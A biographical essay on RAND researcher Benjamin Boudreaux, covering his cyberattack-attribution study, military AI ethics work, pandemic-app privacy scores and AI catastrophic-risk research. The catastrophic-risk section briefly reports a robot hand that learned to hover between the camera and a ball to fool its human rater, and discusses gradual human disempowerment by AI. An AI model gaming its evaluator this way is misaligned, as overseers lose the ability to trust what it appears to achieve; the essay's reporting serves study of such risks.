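# Benjamin Boudreaux: a career from philosophy to policy research at RAND

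## Education, diplomacy and arrival at RAND

Benjamin Boudreaux is a philosopher by training and a former US diplomat who works as a policy researcher at RAND, a non-profit that does research for governments and other clients. He writes mainly about the ethics and governance of new technology, especially artificial intelligence (AI). His work on AI covers its military use, its role in surveillance, and the large-scale harm it might cause. In *Will We Know If AI Takes Over?* (2026), a RAND interview about his most recent research, he discusses how people could hand over their decisions to machines without noticing. He also teaches ethics at RAND's graduate school.

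RAND's clients include government agencies, foundations and private firms. Much of its work concerns defence. It has separate research divisions for the US Air Force and the Army, as well as divisions for national security, homeland security, health and education. A client can set the research question as well as fund the work, as Microsoft did for *Stateless Attribution* (2017), a study by Davis, Boudreaux and colleagues of how to establish who is behind a cyberattack. RAND states in such reports that they do not necessarily reflect the opinions of its clients and sponsors.

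Specialists also criticise a report in draft. Herbert Lin, Isaac Porche and Martin Libicki wrote formal critiques of *Stateless Attribution* before RAND published it. The report relies on Lin's articles at several points, and Libicki had co-written an earlier RAND study that discussed some of the same options.

Policy researchers work mainly on projects. A RAND advertisement for a researcher on AI and information security described the job as managing and leading projects meant to influence policy in government and industry. RAND grades its behavioural and social scientists as associate, full or senior researchers, according to another advertisement. A project usually ends in a report with several authors, which makes it hard to tell one contributor's views from another's, and this is true of most of Boudreaux's publications.

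### Philosophy, a prison classroom and the State Department

Boudreaux earned a B.A. in economics and philosophy at New York University, an M.S. in foreign service at Georgetown University and a Ph.D. in philosophy at the University of California, Berkeley, according to *Benjamin Boudreaux*, a short profile from the Poynter journalism institute. The Georgetown degree is a professional degree for people entering diplomacy and other international work. Public profiles do not describe his doctoral dissertation.

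He has also taught philosophical ethics and government to people incarcerated at San Quentin, a California state prison across the bay from Berkeley.

Before joining RAND, Boudreaux was a diplomat in the State Department's cyber policy office. Poynter describes his work there as promoting "security, stability, and human rights in cyberspace". An office of this kind tries to get governments to agree on what they may do to one another's networks and to the people who use them, while other agencies defend computers. The work includes human rights partly because a government can present censorship as a security measure.

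These agreements were called "norms of state behaviour in cyberspace". A norm here is a shared public expectation, short of a treaty, about what governments will and will not do. The main text is a consensus report that a United Nations group of governmental experts issued in 2015. The leaders of the G20, the group of large economies, made a similar statement the same year. As Davis and colleagues recount, the United States, Russia and China all affirmed in these documents that international law applies to cyberspace. They also accepted that states should refrain from cyberattacks that impair critical infrastructure, such as a power grid.

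Neither document prohibited espionage, so the norms did not cover thefts of government files like the one in which intruders copied 21.5 million personnel records from the US Office of Personnel Management. Nobody was responsible for checking whether states followed the norms, either. International agencies monitor compliance with the treaties on nuclear and chemical weapons, but cyberspace had no such treaty, and the US government, among others, had said it would not support one modelled on arms control.

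Every UN member state endorsed the 2015 cyber norms in 2021. *Creating Accountability for Global Cyber Norms*, published by the Washington think tank CSIS, presents this as substantial progress but concludes from the record since 2015 that agreement alone is not enough. A government that breaks a norm in secret can deny it, so someone has to show convincingly who was responsible.

### Why it is hard to say who carried out a cyberattack

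*Stateless Attribution* addresses that problem. No public profile gives the date Boudreaux joined RAND, but he was there by 3 June 2017, when Defense & Aerospace Report's *RAND's 'Stateless Attribution'* (2017) announced the study and listed its authors. The title page names seven: John S. Davis II, Boudreaux, Jonathan William Welburn, Jair Aguirre, Cordaye Ogletree, Geoffrey McGovern and Michael S. Chase. The subject is close to Boudreaux's diplomatic work, but no chapter has an individual byline, so the argument has to be credited to all seven.

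Attributing responsibility for an attack can mean identifying the machines it came from, the person who launched it, or the government or organisation on whose behalf that person acted. Lin (2016), in *Attribution of Malicious Cyber Incidents*, points out that the last of these raises legal and political questions as well as factual ones. If a government knows that hackers on its territory are attacking a neighbour and does nothing, or encourages them without giving an order, even perfect technical evidence would not settle how much of the blame belongs to the state.

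The technical evidence is rarely perfect. An attacker can be anywhere in the world and route the attack through other people's computers without their knowledge. In the 2016 attack on Dyn, a company that helps direct internet traffic, compromised devices with millions of addresses around the world flooded the company with traffic, disabling many websites. Intrusions can go unnoticed for months or years. Computer networks have no equivalent of a fingerprint, since an attacker can change addresses, disconnect devices and borrow another group's tools.

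Investigators therefore use different kinds of evidence, which Davis and colleagues sort into technical traces, political motive and intelligence. Intelligence includes intercepted communications, human informants and open sources. The 2016 theft from Bangladesh's central bank shows how investigators combine them. Hackers sent false instructions through the SWIFT interbank messaging system, trying to withdraw $951 million from the bank's account at the Federal Reserve Bank of New York. They moved $101 million before the Federal Reserve stopped them, and most of the $81 million that went to the Philippines was never recovered.

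The obvious motive was money, which suggested ordinary criminals, but researchers found that the malware shared code with tools from earlier attacks by a group known as Lazarus, including the 2014 attack on Sony Pictures. The code also contained odd misspellings, such as "fandation" for "foundation", that would help link it to any later attack with the same mistakes. A year after the theft, US intelligence officials suggested, without publishing evidence, that North Korea was involved.

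Clues of this sort can also be planted. In April 2015 hackers took the French television network TV5Monde off the air for 18 hours and filled its social media accounts with propaganda for the Islamic State group. The technical traces pointed to the group, and so did the motive, since a Western broadcaster was a target it would be expected to choose. Within about two months the security firm FireEye had traced the attack to hackers linked to the Russian government, and French investigators were moving toward the same conclusion. The case shows why a reliable test is hard to devise, because if investigators treated one kind of trace as decisive, capable attackers would concentrate on forging it.

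However, Lin notes that attackers cannot be confident of staying hidden, and he sees that risk as the basis for any deterrence.

### Why findings meet disbelief

A correct finding is of limited use if nobody accepts it. Davis and colleagues treat persuasion as a separate problem from detection, which is the more original part of their diagnosis. Governments with good evidence often will not publish it, because doing so would expose how they got it. After the Sony attack, the FBI named North Korea, citing in general terms similar malware, overlapping infrastructure, and a resemblance to earlier attacks on South Korean banks. It withheld the underlying evidence to protect its sources, and some security specialists said publicly that they were not convinced.

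Much the same happened after the theft of emails from the Democratic National Committee, the governing body of the US Democratic Party. In October 2016 two US agencies issued a joint statement blaming Russia's most senior officials, but it contained no evidence. Experts also criticised the technical report that followed. Russia denied the charge.

Political motives add to the doubt. A government usually accuses another state for a reason, such as preparing for sanctions, and the accused state can point to that reason instead of answering the charge. Haste also adds to the doubt, as when Ukraine's security service blamed Russia for an attack on the country's power grid before the energy ministry had set up its commission to investigate.

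Private security companies do much of the investigating, and they have credibility problems of their own. Dramatic findings are good marketing, so firms have an incentive to publish early and claim more than their evidence supports. Some have ties to governments. The CIA's investment fund helped finance FireEye, and journalists have accused the Russian firm Kaspersky Lab of ignoring suspected Russian attacks. The companies also use different names for the same hackers. FireEye called one group associated with Russian military intelligence APT28, while Kaspersky called it Sofacy, Microsoft called it STRONTIUM and the US firm CrowdStrike called it FANCY BEAR.

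This diagnosis is based on 19 incidents between 1986 and 2017 and on conversations with practitioners. Davis and colleagues chose the incidents for their variety and say they are not a representative sample. The cases show that a public accusation can fail to persuade, but not how often that happens or whether more openness would have changed the doubters' minds.

### A consortium without states

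*Stateless Attribution* proposes a permanent body, provisionally called the Global Cyber Attribution Consortium, to investigate major cyberattacks and publish its findings. Its 20 to 40 members would come from technology companies, universities and research organisations across rival countries. Davis and colleagues would exclude governments because they rely on evidence they will not publish, would try to bend findings to their national interest, and would steer the body away from cases that might expose their own operations. Without governments as members, the body would also need no treaty, so it could be set up without waiting for the United States, Russia and China to agree on one.

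An investigation would begin with a request from the victim, who would give the investigators access to its networks. The consortium would choose which requests to accept. One suggestion is to let a minority of members put a case on the agenda, as at the US Supreme Court, where four of the nine justices can agree to hear a case. A small team, often of fewer than ten people, would examine the technical evidence while other members looked for flaws in its conclusions. Members would analyse the evidence separately before comparing results, partly so that competing firms would not have to reveal their methods to each other.

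The consortium would then look for a consensus, and record majority and minority opinions if it found none. Interested parties would have a fixed period to reply before publication. The consortium would state its confidence in each finding, and where the evidence was insufficient it could announce that only government intelligence would settle the matter. It would not recommend punishment. It would be permanent because hackers reuse code and equipment across attacks, so investigators who follow a group for years can make links that a team assembled for one case would miss.

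Microsoft had already proposed an international attribution body, modelled on the International Atomic Energy Agency, and so had a group writing for the Atlantic Council, a Washington think tank. Both plans gave states a role. RAND's researchers disagreed with this even though Microsoft sponsored their study, which is some evidence of independence. But the report also lists Microsoft as a possible member of the consortium and as one of the companies that might pay for it.

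Davis and colleagues concede two weaknesses, funding and the lack of access to government intelligence. International organisations are normally funded by fees from member states, but the consortium would have no member states. One option they suggest is for charitable foundations to pay at first, on condition that the consortium later seek funds from a body such as the United Nations. That is hard to reconcile with the reasons for excluding governments. Some cases will also require government intelligence, and these may well include attacks by the most careful states, where an independent verdict would be most useful.

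The main objection from outside is to centralising attribution at all. Kristen Eichensehr (2020), then an assistant professor at the UCLA School of Law, argued that an international body should supplement, not replace, the current mix of governments, companies and researchers. She thanks "Ben Boudreaux" among those who commented on her article. In her view, attributions are more likely to strengthen defences, deter attacks and help avoid conflict when many parties make them. Her shorter piece, *Decentralized Cyberattack Attribution*, adds that findings from outside government often come faster and in more detail than official ones, and that they fill gaps where governments choose to stay silent. A new institution would take a long time to start working.

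Some of this does not apply to *Stateless Attribution*, which expected its consortium to work alongside states' own attribution efforts. But it also called for common methods, names and measures of confidence, and complained that nobody had "the final, trusted word". Several of its own cases support Eichensehr. CrowdStrike publicly blamed Russian hackers for the Democratic National Committee intrusion months before the US government did. In the Sony case, a coalition of private firms published technical evidence in 2016 that supported the FBI's account, after the FBI had declined to release its own. Both happened without a new institution, though neither finding ended the argument over who was responsible.

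## Research on the ethics of military AI, 2019 to 2023

After the study of cyberattacks, Boudreaux turned to military AI, meaning any use of AI by armed forces, from managing supplies to choosing targets. He was one of seven RAND researchers who examined its ethics for the US Air Force. They delivered their report in October 2018, but it was not approved for public release until March 2020. In January 2019, he published a short commentary on his own, setting out his views.

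### The "ethics gap"

*Does the U.S. Face an AI Ethics Gap?* (Boudreaux, 2019) starts from the fear, voiced by members of Congress, military officers and technologists, that the United States was losing an AI arms race. China had a national plan, heavy investment and access to enormous amounts of data. If Americans also objected to uses of AI that their rivals accepted, the US military would face a constraint that others did not. Boudreaux calls this supposed disadvantage an "ethics gap".

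The phrase recalls the "missile gap" of the Cold War, when US officials worried that the Soviet Union had gained military superiority, as they also did about bombers and space. Boudreaux points out that those gaps proved illusory, but he does not assume that this one is too, and he first sets out the evidence for it. Google had dropped its contract for Project Maven, a Pentagon programme that uses AI to recognise objects in drone footage, after employees protested, whereas American companies in the Cold War had considered such work a patriotic duty. China was experimenting with "social credit" systems that score citizens on their behaviour. The Pentagon had also bound itself to a policy requiring "appropriate levels of human judgment" in the use of autonomous weapons, which, once activated, can select and attack targets without further human action.

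Boudreaux first separates the risks into ethical, technical and strategic ones. One ethical risk is that nobody could be held accountable for a machine's wrongful killing. A technical risk is that a system may not work as its testers expect, and a strategic risk is that armed drones may spread to terrorists. China and Russia have selfish reasons to care about the technical and strategic risks, because weapons that escape control or spread to others could destabilise their own regimes. The gap is therefore narrower on those risks, and Boudreaux sees room for confidence-building measures like those the Cold War powers negotiated. These could include common testing standards or more openness about how each country reviews new weapons.

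Boudreaux accepts that the countries differ on the ethical risks. He argues that this difference could be "a source of U.S. strength" because ethical conduct helps keep the public's support, which matters more now that details of military operations leak onto the internet. It could also attract engineers, technology companies and allies. Apart from any advantage, he says, the ethical concerns reflect humanitarian values that "matter deeply".

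Boudreaux's point about shared interests is the more convincing part of his argument. The claim that ethics brings strength is plausible, but he offers no case in which restraint won the Pentagon a partner. The Google example fits this claim poorly, since the Pentagon's policy had been public for about six years when the company withdrew. Boudreaux also appeals to values. If those values matter in themselves, they should hold even when they put the United States at a disadvantage, and he does not say how large a disadvantage would be acceptable.

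### The Air Force study

Morgan, Boudreaux and colleagues (2020) had already examined the same problem at length in *Military Applications of Artificial Intelligence*. Kenneth Bray, the Air Force's director of intelligence, surveillance and reconnaissance resources, commissioned the study, and RAND's Air Force division, Project AIR FORCE, carried it out. Bray asked, among other things, whether ethical limits gave the United States, China or Russia a weakness that an opponent could exploit.

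Boudreaux's co-authors were Forrest Morgan, Andrew Lohn, Mark Ashby, Christian Curriden, Kelly Klima and Derek Grossman. The team drew on a recent RAND paper by Lohn and Edward Geist on whether AI could raise the risk of nuclear war. The title page does not credit chapters or methods to individuals. The commentary sorts risks much as the report's third chapter does, which shows that Boudreaux agreed with the scheme but not that he devised it.

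The team read Chinese, Russian and Western publications and interviewed 29 experts, 24 with a fixed set of questions and five informally. The experts included AI researchers, former Pentagon officials, retired generals, and specialists on China and Russia. Interviewers also presented short scenarios. In one, a missile that seeks out air-defence radars normally needs an operator's approval to attack, but attacks on its own if it loses contact. The final version of the scenario places the target near homes and schools.

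No two experts defined AI in exactly the same way. The benefit they mentioned most often was faster decisions, and the most common risk was making decisions too fast. When asked specifically about ethics, 11 raised the danger that a machine would make a decision a person should make, and nine raised the danger that people would trust the machine too much.

To gauge public opinion, the team ran a 26-question survey on Amazon's Mechanical Turk, a website where people do small tasks for pay. The main text reports about 2,500 respondents, but the methods appendix lists 2,047 responses. The team analysed 1,586 of these after discarding the fastest, the slowest and those that looked careless. The sample was not representative. Democrats were overrepresented, and 53 percent of participants had at least a four-year degree, compared with 30 percent of the population.

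The answers depended heavily on the situation. Almost 70 percent of respondents objected to missiles that search for and destroy targets without human authorisation, and 53 percent wanted the United States to work with other countries to ban autonomous weapons, but 63 percent supported continued investment in military AI. Forty percent would accept American use of autonomous weapons if the enemy was winning a battle without them, and 67 percent would accept it if the enemy was winning with them. Morgan and colleagues read this as a warning about escalation, since each side would feel entitled to follow the other. They acknowledge that extending the results to other countries is an assumption, because the survey asked only Americans.

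Respondents worried much less about software that advises people. About 87 percent accepted a program that analyses data to locate enemy targets. They disliked making fake videos of foreign leaders in compromising situations more than anything else in the survey, with 76 percent objecting.

### Three kinds of risk, three countries

The report classifies the risks of military AI as ethical, operational or strategic. The ethical risks concern the laws of war, accountability, human dignity, and rights such as privacy. For example, a face-recognition system built for the army could help a dictator find dissidents.

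Operational risks arise when a system does not do what its users intend. In 2003 an American Patriot missile battery shot down a British Tornado aircraft, killing both crew members. Morgan and colleagues attribute this and similar Patriot accidents to "automation bias", the tendency to accept a computer's answer without looking for evidence against it. Hackers could also corrupt the data a system learns from.

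Strategic risks affect relations between states. If AI became good enough to find all of a country's nuclear launchers, that country might fire first for fear of losing them. A "flash war" could also break out if opposing systems reacted to each other faster than diplomats or commanders could intervene. The name comes from the 2010 "flash crash", when automated trading drove US share prices down within minutes. Paul Scharre, who led the team that wrote the Pentagon's first policy on autonomous weapons and was one of the experts RAND interviewed, later discussed flash wars with 80,000 Hours.

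Morgan and colleagues admit that the categories of risk overlap. A philosopher could reasonably call many of the operational risks ethical. The categories are mainly useful for comparing countries, because a government that ignores one kind of risk may still take another seriously.

The United States had the longest record, and a cautious one. The Navy once had an anti-ship missile that could search for a target by itself, but never used it that way and withdrew it for fear that it would hit the wrong ship. Accidents encouraged this caution. During a 1996 exercise, an automatic gun on a Japanese ship shot down the American aircraft that was towing its target, although the crew ejected safely. Most newer American investment was going into intelligence analysis and logistics. The Pentagon's 2012 directive on autonomous weapons was the most advanced policy any country had published.

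China was calling for a ban on autonomous weapons while developing drone swarms and stealth attack drones. It proposed to define autonomous weapons so narrowly that the ban would probably have covered nothing it was building. It had little legal review of new weapons, and its technology companies were unlikely to refuse the army's requests. Russia opposed a ban outright. It said each state should decide what human control means, and suggested that an algorithm might count as human control because a human had written it. Morgan and colleagues conclude that Moscow "may feel that ethics is a luxury it cannot afford".

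The team still expected both governments to worry about unreliable weapons, perhaps more than the US government did, because both militaries prize central control. Russia also had the experience of a near-disaster in 1983, when a Soviet warning system reported five incoming American missiles and the duty officer, Stanislav Petrov, correctly decided that it was a false alarm. Bray had asked about exploitable weaknesses, and the team found none in any of the three countries. This supports Boudreaux's scepticism about the ethics gap, though only for the systems that existed in 2018.

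### Six recommendations

Three of the recommendations are for the Air Force and the Office of the Secretary of Defense. One is to prepare forces for a world in which military AI is common, which includes training operators to trust machines neither too much nor too little. Another is to understand and address the ethical concerns of technologists, companies and the public. The third is to explain publicly what the Pentagon already does to limit the risks.

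The other recommendations require work with the State Department. Morgan and colleagues want officials to follow the United Nations talks on autonomous weapons, where even vague Russian and Chinese papers may contain useful information. They also recommend closer technical cooperation and common policies with allies, and confidence-building measures with China, Russia and other states that are developing military AI.

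The tone is more competitive than that of the commentary. The team writes that not competing with China and Russia would be "to cede the field", which would be "unacceptable". Boudreaux is an author of both texts, so the difference may reflect the sponsor's needs or the views of seven people more than any change of mind. The advice on public outreach also conflicts slightly with the advice to take critics seriously. One stated aim of the outreach is to avoid a backlash against "killer robots" and the limits on policy that might follow, but some critics want those limits.

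### Who answers for an autonomous weapon

Military engineers describe human control by a person's place in the "loop" of finding a target and deciding to attack it. A person in the loop must approve each attack, a person on the loop watches and can stop the weapon, and a weapon with humans out of the loop proceeds without either check. The difference may be one software setting, as on the US Navy's Aegis air-defence system, where an operator can change modes by pushing a button. Michael Horowitz, whose 2016 opinion survey the RAND team built on, says in ChinaTalk's *Autonomous Weapons 101 + Dario v Hegseth* that about 40 militaries have fielded autonomous weapon systems since the early 1980s.

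Human Rights Watch and the Campaign to Stop Killer Robots, a coalition founded in 2013, want a treaty to ban fully autonomous weapons, partly on legal grounds. The laws of war require soldiers to distinguish civilians from combatants and to avoid civilian harm that is excessive relative to the military gain. Campaigners doubt that a machine can tell a frightened civilian from a threatening fighter, and they say weighing lives against a military objective takes moral judgement that calculation cannot replace.

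They also argue that autonomous weapons leave an accountability gap. It makes no sense to blame or punish a machine, but the commander did not choose the particular target and the programmer did not choose the battle. Civil courts can hold a manufacturer liable for negligence, but the laws of war have no equivalent. In cyber operations, as Boudreaux knew from his work on attribution, it may not even be clear which country attacked.

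Christof Heyns, a former UN investigator of unlawful killings, raised a further objection, that "death by algorithm" treats people as interchangeable. On this view, even a perfectly accurate machine would wrong the people it killed, because it cannot understand what killing means.

Morgan and colleagues leave the argument about dignity open. They report the legal counterargument that a weapon unfit for a crowded city may be lawful in the open ocean, so the law prohibits particular uses rather than the whole category. On accountability, they rely on the Pentagon's *Law of War Manual*, which places legal duties on people, not weapons. A person must not use an autonomous weapon where they expect it to cause excessive civilian harm, and their duty to take precautions may increase with the weapon's autonomy. Robert Latiff, a retired Air Force major general, told the team that commanders should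 be responsible for autonomous weapons, as they are for conventional ones.

The report endorses human involvement throughout a system's life, from national policy and design through testing and rules of engagement to the assessment of damage after an attack, so the commander would not bear responsibility alone. Designers would limit how long a weapon can operate, how far it can travel and which tasks it can perform. Operators would need enough information to understand its decisions and, where the mission allows, a way to stop it.

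This is a good answer to the charge that nobody is ever responsible. A commander who sends an untested weapon into a town has made a blameworthy decision, whatever the machine does next. The answer is less successful for a system that learns, which could pass its tests and then do something that neither its designers nor its commander could have foreseen. It seems unfair to blame them for that. Morgan and colleagues acknowledge the objection and do not claim to have refuted it. In response, they would require predictable behaviour before a weapon enters service and continued data collection afterwards, but they also say that testers cannot anticipate every condition a learning system will meet. Involving more people over a system's life gives investigators more decisions to examine, but it also makes it easier for each person to blame someone else.

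Human approval does not guarantee good judgement. In 1988 a human operator on the USS *Vincennes* fired the missiles that destroyed Iran Air Flight 655, a civilian airliner. Software that only gives advice can also weaken human control, though less visibly. Analysts may pass a machine's findings up the chain of command until a senior officer approves a strike without knowing that an algorithm picked the target. The officer would be legally responsible for a choice that was largely made before it reached them.

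The report also makes a large exception to its general rule that a human should authorise each use of lethal force. It recommends that US forces be able to match an enemy that goes fully autonomous, provided they obey the laws of war. The exception is understandable in a report for an air force, but it would make the rule weakest in a fast war between two well-armed opponents, where the danger of escalation is greatest.

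A ban would probably not do better, mainly because compliance would be hard to verify. Inspectors can count missiles, but a software setting is easy to hide and quick to change. The Campaign to Stop Killer Robots listed 26 states in favour of a ban, most of them without advanced military AI, while the United States, Russia and Britain opposed a new treaty. Morgan and colleagues correctly judged that a treaty was unlikely soon. Some European governments preferred a non-binding declaration, much like the cyber norms Boudreaux had worked on as a diplomat.

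However, the chapter on China contains evidence that treaties can help even when compliance is imperfect. After signing the UN protocol on blinding lasers, China stopped making a weapon designed to blind people permanently, though it later developed lasers that blind temporarily. It showed less restraint with landmines and cluster munitions, where it had not joined the treaties. The chapter suggests that supporting China's proposed ban, with changes to the definition, might serve American interests, but none of the six recommendations addresses this.

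### From the report to the rules of 2026

Boudreaux later told the science magazine Undark that the United States had stated "a very active interest in integrating AI across all warfighting functions". This fits the point made in the report that autonomous weapons are only one part of military AI, and that intelligence and planning software deserve attention too. He returned to the question of human control in 2026, proposing minimum levels of human participation in military decisions.

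US practice has since moved faster than the rules. In January 2023 the Pentagon revised its directive on autonomous weapons and kept the requirement for appropriate human judgement, but it can change this policy without a vote in Congress. The Belfer Center at Harvard describes legal limits on autonomous weapons and decision-support software as a work in progress. In March 2026 Bateman and Manson (2026), in *Inside the Pentagon’s AI War Machine*, discussed American use of AI in the war with Iran and fully autonomous weapons already in testing, with key details still hidden from the public. In Tech Policy Press' *Project Maven and the Age of AI Warfare*, Manson says that US forces are using Maven in combat on an unprecedented scale. US forces had reported hitting more than 12,000 targets, although she cautions that AI may not be the reason for the pace. The Pentagon has therefore done much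 more to adopt military AI than to explain it to the public, though RAND recommended both. It has also had trouble with technology companies again. In February 2026, according to The Nation (2026), the AI company Anthropic insisted on limits to the military use of its model Claude, and its chief executive, Dario Amodei, named fully autonomous weapons and mass domestic surveillance as uses that could undermine democratic values.

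## Privacy, surveillance and catastrophic risk, 2020 to 2024

In 2020 Boudreaux's work widened from armed forces to include civilians. The military AI report listed privacy among the rights at risk but was mainly about how states fight. Two other RAND reports from that year deal with the data that phones, watches and medical implants collect about ordinary people. By 2024 he was working on harms that could affect everyone.

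### Scoring the pandemic apps

*Data Privacy During Pandemics* (Boudreaux, DeNardo and colleagues, 2020) describes five kinds of mobile phone programme that governments used to help contain COVID-19. These programmes tracked symptoms, mapped the movement of populations, traced the contacts of infected people, enforced quarantine orders or issued "health passes" that allowed people to move around. Boudreaux is the first author, and his co-authors are Matthew DeNardo, Sarah Denton, Ricardo Radaelli-Sanchez, Katie Feistel and Hardika Dayalani.

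The team feared what they call "surveillance creep", in which governments would keep the programmes after the emergency. Officials could use the data to repress minorities, criminals could use it for fraud, and an employer or insurer could hold a person's medical history against them. Poor and marginalised people would be least able to recover from such harm, and might also miss the health benefits if a programme left them out.

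Privacy also matters to public health. People who distrust a programme may refuse to install its app or even to get tested, which leaves officials with data that does not represent the population.

The team created a scorecard of 20 questions. RAND's *Strengthening Privacy Protections in COVID-19 Mobile Phone–Enhanced Surveillance Programs*, a brief on the study, lists them all. The researchers drew the questions from privacy laws such as the European Union's General Data Protection Regulation, and from documents by advocacy groups, technology companies and officials. On each question, a programme scores "fully satisfied", "partly satisfied", "not satisfied", "unclear" or "not applicable".

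The brief examines the exposure notification system that Google and Apple built together, which health authorities could use as the basis for their own apps. A phone using it broadcasts random, changing identifiers over Bluetooth, and nearby phones store the ones they receive. A user who tests positive can choose to add their identifiers to a list. Other phones check the list periodically and warn their owners if they find a match.

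| Category | What the questions cover | Google and Apple's score |
|---|---|---|
| Transparency | Answers to privacy questions, outside audit, open-source code, disclosure of the types of data collected, users' access to their own data | 2 fully, 1 partly, 2 unclear |
| Purpose | Use for COVID-19 only, no secondary uses, no police access, minimum data | 4 fully |
| Anonymity | Hidden identities, ban on re-identifying people | 2 fully |
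| Informed consent | Freedom to opt out, consent to the specific purpose, withdrawal of consent, deletion of data | 4 fully |
| Temporal limitations | End date for the programme, limits on keeping data | 2 not satisfied |
| Data management | Encryption, storage on the phone, security policies | 1 fully, 2 partly |

The system therefore fully satisfied 13 of the 20 criteria. It did well on the criteria about purpose because only public health authorities could use it and apps that tracked location could not access it. It had no end date, and once the companies built it into their operating systems, it might stay on phones indefinitely.

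The questions were short, but scoring the system against them took judgement. The researchers marked it "unclear" on audits because the answer would depend on each app, but "not satisfied" on time limits for much the same reason. They passed it on re-identification because the design makes this very difficult, although the criterion was whether the programme prohibits attempts. Several of the passes also rely on the companies' own statements.

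The team scored 40 programmes in 20 countries and found large differences even between programmes with the same purpose. Australia's contact-tracing app, COVIDSafe, fully satisfied 16 criteria and partly satisfied two. South Korea's text alerts, which used location data, fully satisfied four, partly satisfied two and failed nine; the other five were unclear or did not apply. Across all the programmes, the most common failures were having no open-source code, no end date and no barrier to police access.

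These totals weight every criterion equally, though a barrier to police access probably protects people more than published code does. Boudreaux and colleagues did not measure how many people used each programme or how well it worked, so the scorecard cannot show whether South Korea controlled the disease better in return for less privacy. The brief does say that audits, end dates and limits on keeping data would reduce effectiveness little or not at all. That is plausible, since none of them changes what an app does during the emergency, but the study did not test it.

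Under the recommendations, US states would do most of the practical work. They would score programmes before adopting them and consult the communities most exposed to the virus or to past surveillance. The federal government would keep a public registry of scores and clarify which agencies could use the data. The brief also supports a national data privacy law. Officials who had good reason not to meet a criterion could use the scorecard to say so openly, which is perhaps its best use.

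### Devices in and on the body

Many people already wear devices that collect more intimate data than a contact-tracing app does. *The Internet of Bodies* (2020), by Mary Lee, Boudreaux, Ritika Chaturvedi, Sasha Romanosky and Bryce Downing, examines the industry behind these devices. Andrea Matwyshyn, a professor of law and engineering, first applied the term "Internet of Bodies" to law and policy in 2016. In a RAND video about the study, also titled *The Internet of Bodies* (2020), Lee, a mathematician, describes the devices as an ecosystem.

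A device belongs to the Internet of Bodies if it contains software, can communicate with the internet directly or through another device, and either collects health or biometric data or can alter how the body works. A sleep tracker qualifies because of the data it collects, and a connected pacemaker qualifies because it controls the heartbeat. An ordinary thermometer doesn't qualify because it can't communicate with the internet.

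The privacy risk arises partly because HIPAA, the main US health privacy statute, binds hospitals, doctors and insurers but generally not makers of fitness trackers. A heart-rate reading can therefore have more legal protection in a clinic's files than in a company's app. The security risks include physical injury, since a hacker could change the dose an insulin pump delivers. They can also extend beyond the wearer, as in 2018, when observers found the outlines of military bases in a map of exercise routes that the fitness company Strava had published.

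The ethical risks concern consent and fairness. An employer or insurer that rewards people for wearing a tracker puts pressure on those who would prefer not to, and people who cannot afford the devices may miss the medical benefits. People also cannot easily give meaningful consent to uses of their data that nobody has yet thought of. Sharing one night's sleep record seems harmless because it reveals little, but years of records combined with location and purchase data could reveal an illness or a pregnancy.

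### The catastrophic risk assessment

In 2022 Congress passed the Global Catastrophic Risk Management Act, which required an assessment of the risks of global catastrophe and human extinction over the next 30 years. The Department of Homeland Security and its emergency agency, FEMA, asked RAND to carry out the assessment. *Global Catastrophic Risk Assessment* (Willis, Narayanan and colleagues, 2024) covers AI, asteroids and comets, nuclear war, climate change, pandemics and supervolcanoes. It defines a catastrophic risk as one that could seriously set back civilisation on a global scale, whether or not anyone expects it to cause extinction.

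Boudreaux is one of 19 authors. The report credits him with work on "crosscutting themes", while Nidhi Kalra and Emily Lathrop covered AI, so its findings on AI are not evidence of his views.

AI differs from the other five dangers because it has no physical effect of its own. The chapter compares it to petrol on a fire. Someone could use AI to cause a catastrophe deliberately, or an AI system could influence something important in a way that nobody intended. The second problem occurred on a small scale when researchers trained a robot hand to grab a ball. They had no direct way to specify success, so a human observer rewarded the hand whenever it seemed to succeed. It learned to hover between the camera and the ball, which looked like grabbing.

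According to the chapter, a machine is unlikely to launch nuclear weapons by itself. The greater concern is software that wrongly tells a leader an attack is under way, the kind of false alarm that Petrov caught in 1983. The pandemic risk, in its account, is that AI could help design dangerous molecules, though an attacker would still have to make them. The slower risks are to economies, governments and infrastructure. In 2012 the trading firm Knight Capital lost $440 million in a day because of a fault in new software, and wider use of AI could make such failures larger and faster. The report also lists human disempowerment among the most serious possible consequences.

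Willis and colleagues give no probability for an AI catastrophe. The geological record lets them estimate that an asteroid about three kilometres across hits the Earth roughly once in ten million years, but for AI they found little empirical evidence or rigorous modelling. They consider the evidence on AI too weak to suggest that the disorder it adds would lead to global catastrophe in the period they studied.

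The report is less clear about the trend in AI risk. One table lists the risk as increasing over the next decade, but the summary says that uncertainty makes any change difficult to determine. The report also offers no measures for recovering from an AI disaster, because nobody knows what form one would take. Its preventive options include testing, human oversight of high-risk decisions, the ability to withdraw a faulty system, and a pause in development until safety rules exist. Its examples date from the time of GPT-4, so its assessment of the evidence applies to 2024. Boudreaux and Alvin Moon, who contributed to the nuclear chapter, later worked on a formal model of how people might lose their agency.

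### A slow-moving catastrophe

Boudreaux gave his own view at a RAND panel in early 2024, some months before the assessment appeared. According to RAND's March 2024 newsletter, he feared "a set of incremental harms that worsen over time" rather than a sudden event, and compared AI to climate change. He said AI might be "a slow-moving catastrophe" because it could weaken the institutions and human agency that people need to live meaningful lives.

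The other four panellists had different worries. Jonathan Welburn, who had worked with Boudreaux on the attribution study, was most concerned about inequality. In his worst case, the owners of capital would hold all the new technology, wealth and decision-making power. He still expected humanity to survive the shock. Jeff Alstott feared AI would give terrorists the knowledge to start a pandemic. He thought the main barrier had been a lack of that knowledge, and no longer a lack of specialised equipment. His view was more pessimistic than the assessment's chapter on AI. Kalra worried more about climate change, nuclear war and inequality than about AI, though she asked what would happen when people could no longer tell fact from fiction. Edward Geist expected AI to amplify "human stupidity" by repeating people's mistakes faster and in larger numbers.

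Welburn and Boudreaux both fear that most people will lose a say in decisions. In Welburn's version, a few people gain the power that others lose, and the remedies could include familiar measures such as taxes or wider ownership. Boudreaux's concern would remain even in an equal society if everyone in it had come to depend on machines.

The panel also disagreed about whether AI threatens humanity's existence. In The Debrief's *Navigating Humanity's Greatest Challenge Yet*, Boudreaux and Alstott say it does, Welburn and Kalra say it does not at present, and Geist is unsure. Boudreaux bases his answer on a broad meaning of "existential" that covers both human extinction and survival without meaningful activity, bodily experience or connection to other people. Someone who uses the word only for extinction could share all his fears and still answer no.

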